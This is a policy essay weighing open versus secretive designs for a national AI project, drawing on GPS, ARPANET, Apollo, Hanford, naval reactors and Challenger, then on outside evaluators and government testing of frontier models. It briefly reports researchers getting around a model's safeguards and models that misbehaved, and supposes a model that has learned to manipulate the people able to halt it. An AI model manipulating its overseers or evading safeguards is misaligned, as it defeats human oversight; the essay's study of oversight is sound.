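The policy of adding errors to the civilian GPS signal soon hindered the government itself. During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the Army did not have enough military receivers and bought thousands of commercial ones, so the Pentagon switched the errors off to let its troops navigate. Later in the decade, the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that removed most of the errors near the coast. President Bill Clinton ended the policy in May 2000, after the Pentagon had shown that it could deny the signal to an enemy in one region while leaving it on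 elsewhere. Civilian accuracy improved about tenfold overnight. In a 2019 study for the US standards agency, RTI International estimated the value of GPS to the American economy since the 1980s at about $1.4 trillion, most of it after 2010.

Civilians got GPS much sooner because it had a military purpose. No company in the 1970s would have paid for two dozen satellites to sell a service that nobody yet wanted. Military concerns then delayed its most valuable uses by a decade, though some of that delay would have happened anyway because few people carried a device that could use the signal.

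### ARPANET and the internet

DARPA, then called ARPA, began linking computers at universities and research institutes in 1969, mainly so that they could share expensive machines. Although the network, ARPANET, was a defence project, very little of it was secret, and its engineers circulated their design notes freely. In 1974 Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published a method for exchanging data between different networks, and this method grew into the rules the internet still uses. The agency also paid programmers to build those rules into a version of the Unix operating system that universities could get cheaply.

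Information about how ARPANET worked was public long before most people could use the network. The agency gave access mainly to its own contractors, and in 1979 only about 15 of some 120 university computer science departments had a connection. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency, funded a network for the other departments from 1981 and a fast national backbone from 1986. The Pentagon moved its operational traffic onto a separate network in 1983, which made it easier to leave the rest of ARPANET open.

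The civilian agency, NSF, also restricted its network, keeping ordinary commercial traffic off the backbone until Congress relaxed the rules in 1992. By 1995 commercial networks had taken over entirely. In the early 1970s ARPA had tried to hand ARPANET to AT&T, the telephone monopoly, but AT&T declined. The internet therefore needed a defence agency to start it, a civilian agency to extend it, and private companies to bring it to the public. This took about 25 years, though cheap personal computers arrived only partway through.

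### How large the spillovers are

Famous successes can show that spillovers happen, but not how large they usually are. The size of spillovers is hard to measure because governments do not hand out research money at random. If officials favour industries that are about to grow anyway, the money will seem to have caused the growth.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, dealt with this by using changes in each country's total defence research budget, with data on 26 industries in the rich countries of the OECD over 23 years. They divided each change among industries in fixed proportions, assigning a large share to aerospace and very little to textiles. Wars and elections drive those budgets, and they have little to do with whether a particular industry is about to do well.

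"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that 10 per cent more government-funded research in an industry led to about 5 per cent more privately funded research the following year. In separate data on 12,586 French firms, the same increase in a firm's government funding raised its privately funded research by only 1.2 per cent, perhaps because much of the benefit goes to neighbouring firms. Since these are percentages, the return on a dollar depends on how much private research an industry already does. In US aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar. The effect on productivity was smaller, as an increase in defence research worth 1 per cent of an industry's output raised its productivity growth from 0.98 to 1.06 per cent a year.

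This is good evidence against the complaint that military research merely takes scientists away from private work. But Moretti and colleagues acknowledged that they did not compare defence research with other public research. They also found that firms in the same industry abroad did more research when a government spent more, which is a problem for a government that wants to keep the benefit for itself.

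*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development, Vannevar Bush's wartime research agency. Between 1940 and 1945 the agency signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, for radar, penicillin, rockets and much else. The paper compares patents in each combination of county and technology before and after the war. The places where the agency had been most active had followed the same trend as others before the war, but by 1970 they were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year.

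The gain came from new firms and inventors that moved in and learned from one another, rather than from the agency's own contractors, patents that built directly on wartime inventions, or later government money in the same places. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their pre-war level. Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other American towns, but patenting in the technologies the agency funded most also grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than abroad. Gross and Sampat warned that the result may not hold today, since the country had little public research before the war and has a great deal now.

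The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) fits neither model completely. Civilians ran it, but it worked in secret and for the war. The government lifted most of that secrecy in 1945. Gross and Sampat's *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* points out that people who want a new crash programme tend to cite the Manhattan Project rather than the OSRD, even though the atomic bomb was one of dozens of programmes that the OSRD had started.

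The evidence on Apollo is much less favourable than its reputation. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) looked for places where NASA would have spent money regardless of their economic prospects. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet spacecraft to list the technologies any country would need to reach space, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in each county were already working on them. They tracked manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

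The industries that got NASA's money grew by 35 to 50 per cent in jobs, capital and output. Other industries in the same county did not grow with them, nor did neighbouring counties. Each dollar NASA spent raised local output by about 30 cents. The usual figure for government spending is 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches. The firms grew without becoming much more productive. In the American Economic Association's interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said this was because NASA's contractors combined and sped up existing ideas and produced little new knowledge for others to use.

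These results probably understate Apollo's benefits. In the working version, Kantor and Whalley (2023) cautioned that they had left out NASA's own research centres, its university grants, the spread of technology abroad and everything other than manufacturing. The method also compares counties with one another, so it is poor at measuring benefits that reach all of them. Cheaper chips helped computer buyers across the country, including in the comparison counties, so most of that gain would not appear in the results.

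Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked at the whole country instead, and they are the only ones of these economists to compare civilian and defence research. They searched the budget histories of five agencies, including the Pentagon and NASA, for postwar funding changes that were not reactions to the economy, then tracked productivity for 15 years after each one. A change in civilian funding that added 1 per cent to the government's accumulated research raised business productivity by about 0.2 per cent, and the gain became clear only after eight years or more. They estimated the return at 140 to 210 per cent and credited civilian research with at least a fifth of postwar growth in business productivity. They found no lasting gain from defence research within 15 years, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

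They also reran the analysis using only changes in NASA's budget and found that productivity rose by about as much as in the first analysis, but later. This is hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's result. The most likely explanation is the difference in method, since a national total includes benefits that a comparison between counties misses. However, the national estimate also depends heavily on the 1960s, when much else was happening in the economy.

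The findings on defence are easier to reconcile. Moretti and colleagues measured private research one year after the public money arrived. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that private research rose at first, by up to 85 cents for each defence dollar after about five years, but later it fell by up to 88 cents. Private firms may well do more research while a defence boom lasts and then cut back.

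On balance this evidence favours civilian programmes, but by less than the gap between "140 to 210 per cent" and "no lasting gain" suggests. The two kinds of spending differ in more than classification. Up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went to basic research, which tends to help more people whoever pays for it, while up to 66 cents of each extra defence dollar went to developing products. Fifteen years is also too short to show much of the benefit from ARPANET and GPS, the two most valuable defence spillovers of the period, because each took about 25 years to reach the general public.

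How the military asks for research also seems to matter. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of Air Force grant competition held at the same time. In one, the Air Force specified what it wanted, and in the other it let firms propose ideas. The open competitions led to more commercial innovation and more technology that the military used. The competitions with set specifications had no positive effect on new technology. A defence programme can therefore improve its spillovers without handing command to civilians, although a project with a single secret specification, as the atomic bomb had, would give up this advantage.

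### Ding's case for diffusion

Chessen and Martell follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose theory implies that spillovers matter for security as well as prosperity. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change how nearly every industry works, most benefit the country that puts them to use across its whole economy. That requires large numbers of ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant ones. For these technologies, Ding rejects the usual view that a country rises by inventing and dominating the most important new industries.

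Ding's main comparison is between the United States and Germany from 1870 to 1914. Germany was the better inventor in many fields. Its firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and its scientists had won about 14 Nobel Prizes by 1914, compared with two for Americans. But the United States became the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to machine tools, which American firms used to make interchangeable parts for guns, then sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers to common standards, so the methods spread easily between industries. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in memory chips in the 1980s but never used computers as widely as the United States did.

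The military origins of machine tools bear on the choice between the two models. Much of the early work on interchangeable parts took place in the Army's own armouries at Springfield and Harpers Ferry, and the Army deliberately spread its methods by letting private gunmakers inspect and copy the machines.

There are several serious objections to Ding's argument. The United States also had more people than Germany, a huge domestic market and plentiful coal and iron, and with only a few historical cases it is hard to say how much of its rise came from diffusion. Ding is also explaining changes that took decades. A country that is behind in a decisive weapon may lose a war long before better engineering education has any effect, and the Soviet Union matched the United States militarily for about 40 years even though its economy was slow to adopt new technology.

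AI might also not fit the pattern. A firm that adopted electric motors had to hire people who understood them and rebuild its factory around them. If an AI system could do much of the engineering itself, a large supply of trained engineers would be worth less, and the country with the best system might gain a lead quickly. But firms would still have to reorganise, and hospitals and power companies would still have to trust the results, so some of the advantage Ding describes would remain.

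Moretti and colleagues found foreign spillovers, which means that an open programme also helps competitors. Because power is relative, openness makes a country more powerful only if its own firms use the results better than foreign firms do. Ding's argument is therefore much stronger for a rivalry that lasts decades than for the few decisive months that Aschenbrenner expects.

### The military as a customer

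AI companies do not depend on the armed forces as chipmakers did in 1963. Even if paid in full, the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic would have covered only about a quarter of 1 per cent of what the company was spending on compute by the third quarter of 2026. Commercial customers and investors paid for the rest, and the Pentagon got the use of a model that it could not have commissioned for that price.

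Trump's June 2026 memorandum directs US national security agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, according to the White House fact sheet. The fact sheet also says the Biden administration's policy left the military dangerously dependent on single vendors.

A closed national project would work against both aims. If the government classified the newest models, the companies could no longer sell them to the public, and the state would have to replace the lost revenue or accept slower progress. If it merged the companies, as some proposals for pooling chips imply, the military would again have only one supplier. The government could reduce the first problem by letting companies keep selling older models while it kept the newest for itself. That might work for a while, but the public models would have to compete with the newest ones for chips and engineers, and foreign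 companies would try to win their customers.

Buying commercially also has limits. Companies design for their largest customers, and the armed forces sometimes need things that nobody else does. The chips of the early 1960s survived radiation from a nuclear explosion no better than ordinary transistors did, which mattered for nuclear missiles but not for office computers. The equivalent for AI might be a model trained on classified intelligence, or one without the restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop. A small closed programme for such needs, run alongside an open commercial market, would cause much less disruption than a project that took over the whole field.

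### Why a developer might hold a model back

The argument for spreading benefits widely is harder to apply to AI, because releasing a model also spreads whatever harm it can do. Criminals can use chips and navigation signals too, but a general-purpose model may give expert skills to someone who had none.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to put its model Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier ones. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to selected organisations, which used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The company wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything as good.

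How dangerous the model was is open to dispute. That June, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. Whether it was much more useful in practice for finding them was less clear. If the trend is a fair guide, other developers would have reached the same level within the year, so restricting the model could give defenders some extra months but not lasting safety.

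The restriction also disadvantaged everyone who was not selected. Large organisations with important software were natural choices, while a small hospital or a town's water company had to wait for its suppliers to issue fixes. The public waited about two months for a model of this class, until Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. Amazon's researchers reportedly got around them almost at once, which led to the June export order. Filters of this kind give the public most of a model's benefits, but they are not a reliable defence against a determined attacker.

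Either model of programme may involve restricted release. A private company chose it here, and a civilian agency leading a national project would sometimes have to do the same. Its closest precedent is Selective Availability, under which the Pentagon kept the accurate GPS signal for itself and gave everyone else a worse one. Clinton could end that policy partly because the Pentagon had found a narrower way to deny the signal to an enemy. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly cut off one customer and keep serving the rest, but it permanently loses that option once it publishes the weights.

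## How each model finds and corrects its mistakes

Anthropic could hold back Claude Mythos Preview only because its own staff had noticed what the system could do. Other dangers go unnoticed, or the people who learn of them fail to act. The whole-of-society and security-only models rely on different people to catch these dangers.

In a whole-of-society programme, an employee, contractor, university scientist or journalist can spot a fault and report it to the agency, Congress or the press. The agency usually investigates first, but a congressional committee or presidential commission can review the same evidence and publish a different conclusion. The agency's head can stop the work, and Congress can cut its funding.

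In a security-only programme, only cleared staff see the work, and compartmentalisation leaves many of them knowing too little to recognise a fault. They can report a fault to a superior, a cleared inspector or a cleared member of Congress, but risk prison if they tell a reporter. The organisation mostly investigates itself, and an order to stop usually has to come from its commander or the president.

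On this description the open model should correct itself better. An accident at NASA and a secret experiment at Hanford seem to confirm it.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, during a launch rehearsal in Florida, a fire inside an Apollo spacecraft killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, conditions in which nylon and Velcro burn fiercely. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut.

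There had been warnings. In December 1965 Samuel Phillips, Apollo's manager, sent North American Aviation, which built the spacecraft, a scathing review of its work. In 1966 an executive at General Electric, another contractor, warned NASA's spacecraft manager about fire in pure oxygen. But NASA had flown all its earlier crews in pure oxygen without a fire, and continued to use it. In the Soviet Union, a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, had died in 1961 after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, but Soviet officials hid the accident until 1986. Learning of his death might not have changed NASA's mind, since NASA already knew of similar fires in American test chambers.

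James Webb, NASA's administrator, persuaded President Lyndon Johnson to let the agency investigate itself, and most members of the review board worked for NASA. The board still published a harsh report of about 3,000 pages within ten weeks. It never identified the exact spark, but it found poor design, workmanship and quality control. NASA was open partly because outsiders forced it to be. Congress held public hearings, where Senator Walter Mondale asked about Phillips's review. NASA's witnesses at first would not confirm that the review existed, and a congressman later made a copy public.

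Engineers then designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced most of the flammable material, and changed the cabin air on the launch pad to 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen. George Low, the new spacecraft manager, chaired a board that had to approve every design change. By July 1969 it had considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341. The first crew flew in October 1968, about 20 months later than planned. The fire probably delayed the Moon landing by less, because the landing also needed the Saturn V rocket and the lunar lander, which were both late.

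### The Green Run

Hanford made plutonium by dissolving used reactor fuel in acid, which released radioactive iodine-131 through a tall chimney. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so operators normally let the fuel sit for about 90 days first. That left about 1/2,400 of the iodine, whereas a quarter would remain after 16 days.

On the night of 2 December 1949, Hanford's operators deliberately dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants, which it expected to use such fresh, or "green", fuel. The test released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, roughly twice the forecast, compared with about 15 curies in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Bad weather kept much of the iodine from dispersing, and it settled on nearby towns and farms. Hanford's radiation staff measured the contamination, but nobody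 told the residents.

Iodine-131 reaches people mainly through milk and collects in the thyroid gland. A public warning to avoid fresh milk for a few weeks would have prevented much of the exposure. The government disclosed the test in February 1986, in 19,000 pages of documents that local campaigners and journalists had pressed it to release. By then it was hard to establish who had been harmed. A study of 3,440 people who had been children near Hanford found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease, but the researchers had to reconstruct those doses from old records and memories of how much milk each child drank. Lawsuits over Hanford's releases continued until 2015.

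The Green Run accounted for only about 1 per cent of the iodine-131 that Hanford ever released. Most of the rest escaped in 1945, when the Army was hurrying to make plutonium. Hanford's experts noticed the problem early and cut yearly releases by more than 90 per cent by 1948, mainly by letting the fuel cool for longer. A closed programme could therefore correct a fault that its staff could measure and wanted to fix. In the Green Run of 1949, however, Hanford's managers chose to accept the risk, and the people exposed to it could not object because they did not know about it.

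The comparison is somewhat too favourable to NASA, because no agency could have hidden the deaths of three famous astronauts. Airborne iodine was easier to hide, because it has no colour at that concentration and any illness it causes looks like other thyroid disease.

### A safe closed programme and an unsafe open one

The US Navy's nuclear reactor programme has been largely secret since Admiral Hyman Rickover set it up in the late 1940s. The programme reports that its reactors have run for more than 7,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Outsiders cannot check every smaller incident, but a large release of radiation would be difficult to hide from other countries. The Navy has lost two nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* in 1963 and the *Scorpion* in 1968, and investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss. But the *Thresher*'s reactor probably shut down as the boat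 sank, and Rickover's office later changed its procedures so that crews could restart a reactor faster.

Rickover's office controlled the reactors from design to disposal. Its own engineers worked at the shipyards and laboratories and reported straight to him, so a contractor's manager could not withhold bad news. Crews had to report small faults, and examiners visited ships to test the crews. Rickover answered to the Navy and to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which made it harder for an impatient admiral to overrule him. The commission's advisory committee on reactor safety, whose members included cleared outside experts, reviewed his designs. Since the 1980s his successors have served eight-year terms, long enough to outlast most of the people who might press them to compromise on safety.

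The Soviet navy's reactor programme was at least as secret as the US Navy's and far more dangerous. In 1961 a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight sailors within weeks, and in 1985 an explosion during refuelling near Vladivostok killed ten people. The US Navy achieved its safer record while also working in secret, so secrecy does not explain the difference.

NASA was still a public civilian agency on 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest previous launch, and the forecast was far lower. NASA's booster managers in Huntsville challenged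 the advice, and Thiokol's executives withdrew it after a private discussion. The senior officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the disagreement.

None of this was a state secret. Managers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the seals, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this the normalisation of deviance. An outside safety panel that Congress had created after the Apollo fire was still operating in 1986. Openness helped more after the accident. A presidential commission questioned the engineers in public, and NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months to redesign the joint. But in 2003 another shuttle, Columbia, broke apart after managers had grown used to a different kind of damage. The accident's investigators recommended that NASA study the Navy's reactor programme.

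| Case | Who noticed the fault | Whom they told | Who investigated | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 1 | Phillips's reviewers and a contractor | Managers at NASA and North American | A NASA board, then Congress | NASA's managers |
| Green Run | Hanford's radiation staff | Their managers | No independent body until the 1980s | Hanford and its government sponsors |
| Naval reactors | Crews, examiners and resident engineers | Rickover's office | Rickover's office, with outside review of designs | Rickover |
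| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Managers at Thiokol and in Huntsville | A presidential commission | Senior launch officials, who never heard the objection |

The Navy's programme differed from the Challenger launch in how easily a person who saw a fault could reach somebody able to stop the work. Rickover's engineers had a direct line to him, and he lost little by delaying a ship. Thiokol's engineers had to go through managers who were under pressure to launch. Apollo's designers had also improved a fairly stable machine for years before its Moon flights, and the Navy mostly stayed with one type of reactor, so engineers in both programmes knew what normal operation looked like. Frontier AI developers have less time to learn this because they replace their product every few months.

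When a programme's leaders and staff agree to take a risk, as they did at Hanford, somebody who does not share the programme's goal must be able to see the evidence in order to protect people outside it. Giving staff direct access to the programme's leaders does not protect those people when both groups accept the risk.

### Designing an AI project that can stop

Hastings-Woodhouse considered this problem for a single US government AGI project and proposed seven safety features, but did not recommend that the government set one up.

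1. Information escalation. Technical teams report at fixed intervals, whenever they increase compute by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed dangerous ability. An emergency channel goes straight to the president. Staff can also take a disagreement to a panel that has to resolve it, with a representative to keep them anonymous.
2. Pauses. Any member of staff can halt a training run at once, and keeping it halted requires approval from increasingly senior people.
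3. A civilian-led board of technical experts, with power from Congress to forbid the training or internal use of a model.
4. Separate teams to audit the safety work and to estimate the risk of catastrophe.
5. A division that follows rivals' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of model weights.
6. A project to develop ways of checking whether other countries are obeying an AI treaty.
7. Limits on how much AI research the project may hand over to AI systems.

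The board would vote before training begins, after the first and largest stage of training, before staff use the model for research, and before the model gets new permissions. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators ask for similar safety cases. If the team could not make the case, the project would wait. Hastings-Woodhouse expected such delays because nobody yet knows how to make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025.

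Under the pause procedure, the person who carries out a request to halt should have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Neither NASA nor the Navy has an equivalent safeguard.

These features would give a closed project much of what protected the Navy's reactors. The board is the weak point. Its members would need clearances, and the project would employ many of the people who know enough to serve on it. The board could overrule the project's managers, but if both shared a mistaken view of the risk, few people outside the project could point out the mistake.

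### Whether one project could afford to slow down

A company that pauses may lose customers to a competitor that does not. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single national project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it, because no American competitor would be left to take advantage.

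This is the best safety argument for centralising the work, but centralising removes only domestic competition. A government project created to beat China would still be in a race, and Hastings-Woodhouse warned that fear of adversaries might lead it to tolerate more risk. Competing companies have also sometimes slowed down. Cotra (2026) noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after their models misbehaved that year.

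The argument against centralisation is that several laboratories can check one another. Each has its own tests and blind spots, and a researcher whose warning is ignored at one company can take a job at another. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, including each company's most capable model, so its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could compare the four developers. Evaluators could not make such a comparison if there were only one project, and a flaw in that project's training method could spread to every model it made.

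Several laboratories are more likely than a single project to find a dangerous flaw, but it is also more likely that at least one of them will carry on after the flaw is known. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each laboratory has a 30 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If four laboratories make independent mistakes, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.3^4, or 0.8 per cent. Now suppose that everyone knows about the flaw, and each laboratory independently has a 10 per cent chance of carrying on regardless. The chance that at least one of the four carries on is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single project.

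Real laboratories use similar methods and hire one another's staff, so they make some of the same mistakes, which makes both differences smaller. A single project could also set up competing internal teams. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted a separate team for each approach to safety, though such teams would still share an employer and probably a model.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

By late 2026 the companies had begun to give some outsiders access. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The access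 is comparable, but METR has less power because it can only publish, while bank regulators can order a bank to change what it does.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four evaluators: METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research. Their access varies. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's own researchers study what happens inside a model. The table gives the terms of three of the two companies' arrangements.

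| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with tools like those of the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; they must involve OpenAI before serious talks with staff it has not approved | OpenAI can request redactions; Apollo Research can use what staff say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence proves it |
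| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, as saying that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research was reporting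 by 4 December that OpenAI had narrowed their pilot, perhaps so far that Apollo could not reach a finding.

The rule on confirming what staff say is the most worrying for error correction. Before the Challenger disaster, the crucial information was an argument between engineers and managers, and a company could decline to confirm that kind of evidence. Apollo Research may say publicly that OpenAI has declined, which gives OpenAI some reason not to decline. Transluce's full findings also go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a fault Transluce found in an internal model would at least reach people who oversee the company.

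METR's first results from Anthropic show how much readers can learn under such terms. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up was more than twofold, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

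The public therefore got a second opinion that differed from the company's, but without most of the reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. Cotra's objection applies here. The science of measuring whether a model might escape human control is so new that outsiders have no accepted standard for auditing a company's claims, and researchers need public evidence to develop one.

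### Government testing behind closed doors

The US Commerce Department has a small centre that tests AI models before release. It has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024 and added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests companies' models and publishes some of its results. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. A tester who answers to the officials promoting an AI programme is in a similar position to Hanford's radiation staff, who could measure a radioactive release but could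 not warn anyone outside.

In August the White House agreed a voluntary testing framework with leading AI companies but declined to publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI, though many details remained confidential. According to Semafor, the government asked companies to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that had not been at the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

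Officials defended the secrecy on national security grounds and because the framework was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, said in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that there might be good reasons to classify the test questions, but none to hide how the programme works. This distinction seems right. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, but publishing who runs the tests, what counts as a failure and what happens next would not reveal the questions.

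It was also unclear who could order a stop after a bad result. The framework is voluntary, though the June export order on Anthropic's models shows that the government can improvise. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July House bill that would have let the government shut down or restrict risky models.

### Making all AI research public

*AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues) proposes a much more open arrangement. In its recommended scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies worldwide catch up with the leaders. Humanity then delays superintelligence until 2040. The openness is meant to let governments see what every developer is doing and enforce limits. It would also let any qualified scientist look for faults.

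The proposal is meant to combine the two advantages in the calculation above by having many laboratories look for faults and an international agreement that makes them all stop when one is found. It would also address Cotra's complaint, because the evidence about risk would no longer be confined to a few companies.

Publishing every method would work only with the agreement, because otherwise it would give the leaders' advances to their rivals and probably speed up the race. Even under the agreement, a country could read everybody else's research while running a secret project, so inspectors would need to be able to find large hidden stocks of chips. Aschenbrenner would say that publishing gives away the lead. Larsen and his co-authors do not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead, or to use it to slow down, so in their view the United States would give up very little.

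## Political control, concentrated power and public trust

The governments in *AI 2040* would monitor all AI developers and enforce limits on them. Someone would need to control officials with that much power. In the United States, much of that job falls to Congress, which approves public spending and can require agencies to account for it. Congress used both powers over Apollo. It also funded the atomic bomb, but very few of its members knew what the money was for.

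### What Congress knew

The War Department hid the atomic bomb's cost in the Army's budget under headings such as "expediting production". By 1944 the sums were so large that the department needed help from members of Congress to get them approved. In February Stimson, Marshall and Bush described the bomb to three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June the department briefed four senators. These seven helped to get the money approved without telling other members its purpose. In May 1945, after a member of the House Appropriations Committee pressed for an explanation, the Army showed five of the committee's members around Oak Ridge. Officials had briefed about a dozen of the 531 members of Congress before the attack on Hiroshima.

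As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee that investigated waste in war spending. In June 1943 it began asking about the Hanford site, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman that the site was part of a secret project, and Truman agreed to leave it alone. He became vice president in January 1945 and still got no proper briefing. Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Truman heard a full account of the atomic bomb only on 25 April, less than 15 weeks before Hiroshima. The project scientists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall had been spying for the Soviet Union for months by then, so Soviet intelligence had known more about the bomb than Truman did as vice president.

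Roosevelt, an elected president, approved the Manhattan Project and could have ended it, which is the best defence of this arrangement. But voters re-elected him in 1944 without knowing the project existed, and his successor had to rely on the officials in charge for nearly everything he knew about it.

NASA, by contrast, had to justify Apollo every year to committees in both chambers. Kennedy requested $5.7 billion for the agency for 1964, and Congress approved $5.1 billion. Congress also cut the 1968 request by about a tenth. It mostly protected funding for the first landing and cut funding for later work. NASA halted production of the Saturn V in 1968, and in 1970 it cancelled the last three planned landings. Public control also gave legislators a chance to benefit their own districts. Albert Thomas, who chaired the House subcommittee that funded NASA, represented Houston, where the agency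 built its centre for spacecraft and crews.

### The civilian commission of 1946

After the war, War Department lawyers drafted a bill to turn the bomb project into a permanent agency. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. Nine part-time commissioners would set policy, and an administrator, who could be a serving officer, would run the work. The president would have little power to remove the commissioners, and scientists who broke the security rules would face long prison terms. May planned a single day of hearings on the bill.

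Oppenheimer and Fermi endorsed the bill, but many younger scientists from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos did not. They lobbied legislators and reporters in Washington and founded the group now called the Federation of American Scientists. Truman withdrew his support, partly because he could not have controlled the commissioners. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill, with full-time civilian commissioners whom the president could remove.

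In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped the Army's supporters. Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a military board that could review the commission's decisions. After a public outcry, he settled for a committee of officers that dealt only with military matters. Truman signed McMahon's bill, the Atomic Energy Act, on 1 August 1946.

The Act changed who gave the orders much more than who could know about the work. Besides the "born secret" rule, it set a maximum penalty of death for passing on atomic information with intent to injure the United States, and it ended the sharing of such information even with Britain. It also created an 18-member Joint Committee of Congress, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". This was a great improvement on the wartime briefings, but other legislators still had to trust colleagues who could not tell them what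 they had learned. At first the committee even chose not to ask how many bombs the country had.

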